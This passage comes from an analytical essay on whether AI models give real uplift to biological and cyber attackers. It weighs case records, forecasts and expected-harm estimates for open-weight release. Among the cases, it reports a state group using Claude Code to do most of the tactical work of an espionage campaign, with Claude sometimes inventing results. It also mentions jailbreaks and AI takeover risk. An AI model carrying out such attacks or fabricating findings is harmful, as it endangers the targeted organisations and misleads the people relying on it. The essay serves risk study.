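All five cases involve trained people with institutions behind them, and at least two of the projects apparently had access to live viruses, so the cases are much more relevant to expert uplift than to novice uplift. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a survey in which more than 100 national security experts named help for less-skilled people and states as AI's chief threat. The best-documented cases in biology instead involve experts who are already using the models for this sort of work, which supports the argument for measuring expert uplift.

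It is hard to say how much the models helped. Anthropic judged that the bird flu researcher received mainly clerical help, and much less than a stronger model would have given. It based that estimate on reading the exchanges and did not compare the researcher's work with what they would have done alone.

The orthopoxvirus application looks more impressive because Claude drafted all of it, including the central hypothesis and the experimental design. If writing it would otherwise have taken three weeks and the project takes two years, Claude shortened the whole effort by about 3%. A better hypothesis could save far more time, but nobody can tell from the exchange whether Claude's was better than what the scientist would have proposed.

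### The espionage campaign of 2025

Computer attacks leave more evidence than early-stage research does, but it is still hard to measure how much uplift AI gives attackers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected that September and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one sequence, the model worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

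The attackers relied overwhelmingly on publicly available security tools, and most of the code they wrote connected these tools to the model. This is close to what the argument about files that cannot be recalled predicts, because the tools were already public and the model operated them. However, a well-resourced state group could have used the same tools without a model.

Several security specialists doubted Anthropic's account. According to heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, Daniel Card called it a marketing stunt, and Kevin Beaumont criticised Anthropic for publishing none of the technical traces that would let others recognise the attacks. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Seun Ajao found many of the details plausible but probably overstated. Katerina Mitrokotsa thought existing software could have achieved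 similar efficiencies. Anthropic reported that Claude sometimes invented results, such as passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check its findings. Anthropic also corrected its summary of the campaign, which had given the model's peak speed as thousands of requests per second. The model made thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

Even an exact figure for the model's share of the work would not measure uplift. Suppose the model did 85% of the work, leaving 15% for people. If people would otherwise have done everything by hand, the same staff could now run almost seven times as many operations. If ordinary automation could already have done 70% of the work, leaving people 30%, the model only doubled their capacity. Neither figure measures the change in each attack's chance of success. Estimating that would require knowing how many of the 30 organisations the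 same group would have broken into without Claude.

By September 2026, Anthropic reported that this way of working had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, including individuals. It judged that some of their campaigns would have required many skilled operators a year earlier. This is better evidence of uplift to less-skilled attackers than the 2025 campaign, and it fits RAND's results with agents, though the comparison with a year earlier is the investigators' judgement.

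### The dispute over the Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Roberts (2026), in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, attributes the theft to North Koreans and expects AI to make such attacks much worse. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, commented on the theft that AI is "making hacking so much easier now" (24/7 Wall St., *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack*, 2026).

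After its own investigation, Binance described an elaborate scheme that included fake job interviews and the hijacking of one of its own AI tools (Landymore, 2026, *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*). In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the security executive Ori Segal argues that this tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI.

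If Segal is right, AI played an important part in the theft because Binance's tool gave the thieves a way in, but it did not add to their expertise. Zhao's comment is compatible with this, because hacking can become easier when victims adopt insecure AI tools. The comment is therefore weak evidence that a model helped the thieves, and a founder also has some reason to prefer an explanation that puts less blame on the company.

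Some commentators inferred the use of AI from the size of the theft. 이 (2026), a Korean lawyer, acknowledges in *사상 최대 8조4000억 무단 인출, AI 사용했을까* that nobody had confirmed that the attackers used AI, but thinks it likely because they got into one of the world's best-protected exchanges. This reasoning is circular as evidence of uplift, because if people assume that AI was behind every unusually successful attack, the record will always suggest that AI makes attacks more successful. Skilled people with months to prepare can also carry out unusually successful attacks.

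### Why the record favours hosted models

Companies found most of these cases by examining activity on their own servers. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists the company's sources as detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and public information. Only the last two could reveal someone who runs downloaded weights in private. Anthropic also analysed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Such a dataset cannot include people who run weights in private, because they have no account to ban.

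Anthropic's September report describes a consultant who used Claude to build a surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service that monitors about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system runs on a local AI model, so Anthropic's ban ended the consultant's access to Claude but did not affect the system. Anthropic knew about the local model only because the consultant had used Claude to build the software around it.

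Differences in detection could heavily bias the public record. Suppose 100 people misuse hosted models and another 100 misuse downloaded open-weight models. If companies discover 30% of the first group and investigators discover 1% of the second, the record will contain 30 cases involving hosted models and one involving open-weight models, even though misuse was equally common. The small number of recorded cases involving open-weight models is therefore little reassurance that such misuse is rare.

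The record also depends on which companies investigate and publish. Anthropic says it selected its most notable and novel cases, so they are not a representative sample even of misuse on Claude. It banned the users in the two toxin cases for evading its regional restrictions, and the same research in a permitted country might not have led to a ban. Anthropic adds that open statements of malicious intent often come from less sophisticated people, so the easiest cases to recognise may be the least dangerous.

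The cases contain a little evidence about the demand for open weights. The bird flu researcher stayed with two weak hosted models, although open models at least as good were probably available by then. Convenience may matter more to such users than privacy, but someone planning a mass killing would have a much stronger reason to avoid being watched.

### The argument from rarity

If lack of expertise were the main barrier to biological attacks, one might expect more attacks by experts. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that the United States alone awards nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences each year. Yet the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people, remain the deadliest biological attack in modern US history. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, counts fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in all of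 history and argues that people with the skill to carry one out do not necessarily want to. On this view, fewer people have the motive than the skill, and an AI tutor would mostly teach people who have no wish to kill.

The argument is right that very few trained biologists want to carry out an attack. But it overstates how many could, because biology doctorates cover a wide range of subjects and, by Righetti's estimate, most people with a laboratory doctorate could not do the relevant work. Batalis draws a more cautious conclusion from the same history, that there are too few cases to know easily whether knowledge or something else has been the barrier. Cybersecurity researchers, by contrast, have a huge number of successful and failed attacks to study.

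#### Amodei's reply

Amodei accepts that large-scale destruction requires both motive and ability, and argues that people who have one tend to lack the other. Someone with the skill to cause an epidemic probably has a long education, a promising career and a lot to lose. A disturbed loner may want to kill many people but lack the skill and discipline. A capable model could give the loner the skill, so the restraint of today's experts would no longer protect against such an attack.

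This is a good answer to the rarity argument, because the behaviour of people with doctorates is a poor guide to how everyone else behaves. One objection is that many known terrorists were fairly well educated, which suggests that skill and motive sometimes go together. Amodei replies that this is to be expected if attacks are difficult, since only the more able attackers succeed and become known. He points to school shootings, which require little ability, as an example of what less able people do when lack of skill does not stop them.

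Amodei also concedes that biological attacks may not appeal to violent people. He calls this "the best objection" and says he has rarely seen anyone raise it. The attacker could become infected, the victims are hard to select, and the method does not suit military-style fantasies. The months of careful work may also require more patience than most disturbed people have, even with a model to guide them.

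He nevertheless considers this "very flimsy protection to rely on". Ideologically motivated terrorists, such as the September 11 hijackers, have been willing to prepare for a long time. Fashions in violence also change without any change in technology. Serial killing was more common in the 1970s and 1980s, and mass shootings became more common later. The present lack of interest in biological attacks is therefore a weak basis for predicting the next few decades, although a fashion for them may never develop.

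The invented figures below illustrate how much the number of attacks depends on the motives and patience of the people who gain the ability to carry one out. In this example, 200,000 people can carry out an attack today, one in ten million of them does so each year, and AI raises the number who can to two million.

| Assumption about the newly able people | Attacks per year | Average time between attacks |
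|---|---|---|
| No AI, so there are none | 0.02 | 50 years |
| As likely to attack as today's experts | 0.2 | 5 years |
| Ten times as likely to attack | 1.82 | about 7 months |
| Ten times as likely to want to, but only one in 100 persists | 0.038 | 26 years |

In the second row, attacks become ten times as common even though motive remains extremely rare. Scarce motive keeps the total low but does not cancel the effect of spreading the skill. The last row supports the sceptics, because a shortage of patience removes most of the increase. This protection could weaken as agents improve, because a model that does more of the work itself would require less patience from its user.

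### What the absence of an attack shows

Nobody has publicly identified a biological attack in which the attacker relied on AI. About 18 months have passed since May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards. If attacks happened independently at the rate in the third row, the chance of seeing none in that time would be about 7%. It would be 74% at the rate in the second row and 94% at the rate in the last row. The absence of attacks is fairly good evidence that current models don't already cause frequent attacks, but it hardly helps distinguish a tenfold increase in the danger from a much smaller one.

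The absence of attacks is also weak evidence about whether models can supply expertise, because attackers could have lacked motive or materials, or safeguards on hosted models could have worked. The 18 months also overstate how long the test has lasted, because the models have improved a great deal in that time and a project begun with a 2026 model might take a year or more. Failed attempts may never become public, and even a successful one could escape notice for a while. Anthropic notes, for example, that a deliberate release of chikungunya would be hard to tell from a natural outbreak because the virus already circulates.

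## Forecasts and estimates of expected harm

There have been too few biological attacks to calculate the risk from the historical record. Some researchers have instead asked experts and skilled forecasters to estimate it, and others have built estimates from assumptions about attackers and epidemics. Both groups try to estimate the probability of a disaster, the subject of premise 4, from uplift, which trials can measure.

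### What forecasters expected of the Active Site trial

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) surveyed 77 people before the results of the Active Site laboratory trial were known: 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Parry and colleagues compared the respondents' median predictions with the share of beginners who completed all three core tasks.

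| | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' predictions fell between those of the other two groups. Superforecasters were the most accurate, although they too expected models to double the success rate. The groups were small and their differences were not statistically significant, so this is only weak evidence that forecasting skill matters more than knowledge of virology.

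The virologists were wrong mostly because they overestimated how well beginners would do without AI. They expected nearly one beginner in three to succeed with just the internet, and they expected models to raise that rate by only a third. The former weapons scientists whom Ben Ouagrham-Gormley interviewed made a similar mistake when they first told her that a terrorist group would find their work easy.

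FRI also asked for the probability that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%. Three months later, 65 of the respondents answered again, knowing the trial's results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial best, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

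That is a modest change for a group that had expected 27% of the beginners with models to succeed and learned that 5% did. Most respondents probably thought the risk depended largely on things other than the beginners' success rate. Their estimates also moved closer together, which Parry and colleagues take as a sign of growing consensus. But respondents had seen each other's forecasts as well as the results, so some may simply have moved towards the group.

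### Why a fivefold uplift might only double the risk

FRI then asked respondents to imagine that the trial was repeated with 2026 models, and that 25% of beginners succeeded with the models and 5% without them. Under that assumption, the median probability of a large outbreak slightly more than doubled, from 0.3% to 0.7%, although beginners with the models were five times as likely to succeed in the laboratory as those without.

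This is reasonable if beginners account for only part of the risk. Laboratory accidents, states and trained specialists could also cause an outbreak, and help for beginners leaves those risks roughly as they were. If beginners account for a share *s* of the original risk and their part becomes five times as large, the total risk is multiplied by

(1 − s) + 5s = 1 + 4s

A rise from 0.3% to 0.7% is a factor of 2.33, which makes *s* about one third. With the same share, a tenfold uplift would quadruple the risk to 1.2%. The median forecast was close to that, at 1.3%, when respondents assumed that 50% of participants succeeded instead of 5%, though they may not have used this calculation.

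Righetti's model of attacks by individuals and very small groups gives a similar share. Its median estimates of the annual chance of an attack are 0.35% from people with laboratory biology doctorates, 0.1% from people with a STEM bachelor's degree and 0.05% from everyone else. The last two groups account for 30% of the total. They include more people who could do the work, but Righetti assumes that specialists are at least ten times as likely to try.

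Risk can also rise faster than uplift, because people are more willing to start a project that looks feasible. In Righetti's scenario, an effective AI coach for both laboratory work and planning makes the share of STEM graduates who could do the laboratory work 11 times as large and doubles the rate at which they try. The risk from that group therefore becomes 22 times as high. A laboratory trial cannot measure this effect, because its participants have already agreed to take part.

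Respondents may also have expected companies to strengthen their safeguards after such an alarming result, so the doubling may be an underestimate for open models.

The respondents' median forecast for the success rate of beginners with models was 7% in a 2026 repeat of the trial and 11% in a 2030 repeat. If the internet-only rate stayed at 6.6%, that would mean almost no uplift in 2026 and a risk ratio of about 1.7 in 2030, well below a fivefold uplift. These forecasts may be too low, because SecureBio and RAND have since found that newer models no longer make several of the mistakes that held beginners back.

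### The 2025 study of epidemic risk

An earlier study, Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters about 13 hypothetical AI capabilities. It reports the median expert's estimates of the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028.

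| Assumption | Annual probability |
|---|---|
| No added condition | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on models and mandatory DNA screening | 0.4% |

The safeguards on models were a requirement to keep the weights of frontier models closed and protections against *jailbreaks*, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. FRI treated the two as a single measure, so the study has no separate estimate of how much closed weights would reduce the risk. The fall from 1.25% to 0.4% also includes the effect of DNA screening, so it does not measure the benefit of closed weights alone.

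Oddly, the experts considered a high test score slightly more dangerous than half of all non-experts being able to make a virus. They may have treated the score as a sign of how fast AI was advancing. Most thought models would not reach it until after 2030, but the question asked them to imagine it by early 2026. Reaching it that early would suggest that much stronger models would exist by 2028.

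OpenAI's o3 had already reached that score by April 2025, but this doesn't mean the risk is now 1.5%. FRI's later survey, which it began planning in August 2025, again produced a median of 0.3%. The comparison is rough because the two surveys had different respondents and slightly different definitions of a disaster, but it suggests that people react more strongly to a hypothetical capability than to one that already exists.

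### Greenblatt's estimate for open release

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimated in mid-2025 that once models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons are openly available, they would cause perhaps 100,000 deaths a year in expectation, with a lot of uncertainty. The estimate, from *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, is relative to a world in which no such models are open and hosted models have high-quality safeguards.

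Most of these deaths come from a small chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which by Greenblatt's figure killed about 30 million people. Greenblatt thinks open release would raise the annual chance of such a pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. A rise of 0.1 points would mean 30,000 expected deaths. Reaching 100,000 would take a rise of about 0.33 points, or pandemics much deadlier than COVID-19 on average. Greenblatt mentions that the harm is heavy-tailed, meaning rare extreme cases contribute much of the average, which probably explains the difference.

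The most important input is the number of people who would attempt an attack with at least slight competence. Greenblatt thinks publicity could greatly change that number, because one widely reported attack might inspire others, as mass shootings have in the United States. Greenblatt also believes that much better DNA screening could remove most of the risk at this level of capability, and that filtering virology out of a model's training data might cut the risk by a factor of two or three.

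| Estimate | Disaster | Assumed change | Annual probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parry and colleagues | Human-caused outbreak with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage | Fivefold uplift in a new trial | 0.3% to 0.7% |
| Righetti | Epidemic with over 10,000 deaths, caused by one to five people | AI coaching in laboratory work and planning | 0.15% to 1.0% |
| Greenblatt | Pandemic like COVID-19 | Open release of models that significantly help amateurs | Somewhat more than 0.1 points higher |

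Righetti's scenario leads to about 12,000 additional deaths a year, far fewer than Greenblatt's 100,000, even though it adds more to the annual probability. This is partly because Righetti's epidemics are smaller, at about 2.5 million deaths each. Righetti's central figure for the scenario, 14,000 deaths a year in total, is also the median of many simulations, with a 90% range of 1,200 to 305,000. Expected harm is an average, and the worst cases raise an average much more than a median. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, that range implies an average of roughly 60,000 to 80,000 deaths a year, which is much closer to Greenblatt's estimate.

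#### Why Greenblatt still sees benefits

Greenblatt values each life at $1 million to $10 million, including wider economic damage, which puts the cost of the deaths at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. Greenblatt doubts that the ordinary benefits of openness are that large, but is more worried about later AI systems that could escape human control, and puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%. Open weights let researchers outside the companies study and modify capable models, and they make the public more aware of what AI can do. Greenblatt thinks this reduces the risk of a takeover by enough that it probably outweighs the deaths.

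Greenblatt does not recommend releasing such models and calls the deaths "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit, but advises people who worry most about a takeover not to campaign against these releases. Greenblatt would probably oppose open release once models could speed up progress in AI algorithms by about half, and considers release more clearly harmful once they could significantly speed up research on biological weapons.

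The trade-off depends on an effect too small to measure. Greenblatt expects AI takeover and other causes to kill perhaps 20% of humanity on average, or about 1.6 billion people. If open weights caused 100,000 deaths a year for ten years, they would only have to reduce this larger toll by one part in 1,600 to offset those million deaths. If they increased it by the same fraction, they would cause two million deaths in total. Greenblatt acknowledges that open weights could also add to the larger risk, for example by helping outsiders make AI more capable.

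#### Objections to the estimate

Several readers objected in the comments. One recalled that the security writer Bruce Schneier held a contest for ideas about how terrorists could do a lot of damage cheaply. He received plenty, yet terrorists have rarely tried to cause as much damage as possible. Greenblatt agreed that the scarcity of attackers substantially reduces the risk, but replied that even a few slightly competent attempts would be enough to justify such low probabilities. His reply reasonably supports a risk above zero, but it gives little support to the figure of 100,000 deaths. A tenth as many attempts would mean about a tenth as many deaths, and no available data can rule out that lower number of attempts.

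Another reader questioned the benefits, saying that safety researchers had barely used the largest open models from DeepSeek and mostly worked with much smaller ones. If small models provide most of the research benefit, developers could publish those and hold back the large ones, which become dangerous sooner. This seems the strongest objection to Greenblatt's conclusion, because it applies even if the estimate of deaths is right. It could weaken if researchers get better tools for working with large models.

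Other readers thought Greenblatt had left out some harms. A wave of attacks might make governments worse at handling AI just when good decisions matter most. Open weights could also give a country such as North Korea a nearly state-of-the-art model that it could not have built itself. If so, the larger risks that Greenblatt uses to justify openness might partly be a reason against it.

### The Belfer Center's predictions

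*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in October 2026, ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such attack may occur. Its co-author Stephen Casper, a computer scientist, predicted in an interview that a very large attack would probably involve either an open-weight model or a poorly safeguarded closed one (Pazzanese, 2026, *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*).

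This prediction is hard to test because, after an attack, almost any closed model that helped the attackers will seem to have had poor safeguards. It also doesn't specify how likely each kind of model is to be involved, which is what matters for premise 3. An attack by either a novice or an expert would fulfil the prediction.

The Belfer Center paper counts an attack as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. FRI's threshold of 100,000 deaths is 2,000 times the first figure. A major attack by the paper's definition could therefore happen soon without suggesting that FRI's epidemic forecasts are too low.

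### Forecasting without past events

Forecasters usually learn how reliable they are by comparing many predictions with what happened. That would take far too long for epidemics that people cause on purpose or by accident. The chance of a decade without one is 97% if the annual risk is 0.3%, and 86% if it is 1.5%. The evidence would favour the lower figure by ten to one only after about 190 years without such an epidemic.

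In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, FRI's Karger says that researchers don't know how to elicit forecasts about very unlikely events. The numbers could be too high or too low, but Karger thinks it is important to record and compare them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, also describes calibration against real outcomes as unresolved. Some participants wanted to explore using language models as simulated experts, since the models' estimates can closely match those of human experts. However, if the human experts are wrong, estimates that match theirs would be wrong too.

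The evidence about failed attempts is poor as well. Righetti notes that public records suggest about 0.3 incidents a year in the United States involving the poison ricin, but some specialists believe more than ten people a year intend to use it. A model based on public cases could therefore underestimate the number of would-be attackers by a factor of 30 or more.

Forecasts also cover only the disasters that somebody thought to ask about. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues argue in *Dark Speculation* (2025) that the main weakness of current risk analysis is that analysts cannot list the possible catastrophes. Righetti's model, for example, leaves out states and larger groups, and Righetti suggests treating its result as a lower bound on total biological risk.

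Forecasters can still be tested on the steps that lead to a disaster, and their record on AI so far is mixed. Most participants in FRI's 2025 study underestimated what models know, predicting the virology test result at least five years too late. The median respondent in the later survey overestimated how much that knowledge would help a beginner, expecting about five times as many successes among people using models as the trial found. These errors don't show whether 0.3% is too high or too low, but they are a reason to distrust any forecast that treats a test score as a measure of danger.

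Estimates of this kind are mainly useful for finding out which assumptions matter. Greenblatt and Righetti disagree more about how many people an epidemic would kill than about whether AI makes one more likely, and another laboratory trial would not settle the disagreement about deaths. But if someone repeated the Active Site experiment with current models and a quarter of the beginners succeeded, the forecast of 7% would be clearly wrong. FRI has already recorded how much its respondents think the risk would rise in that case.
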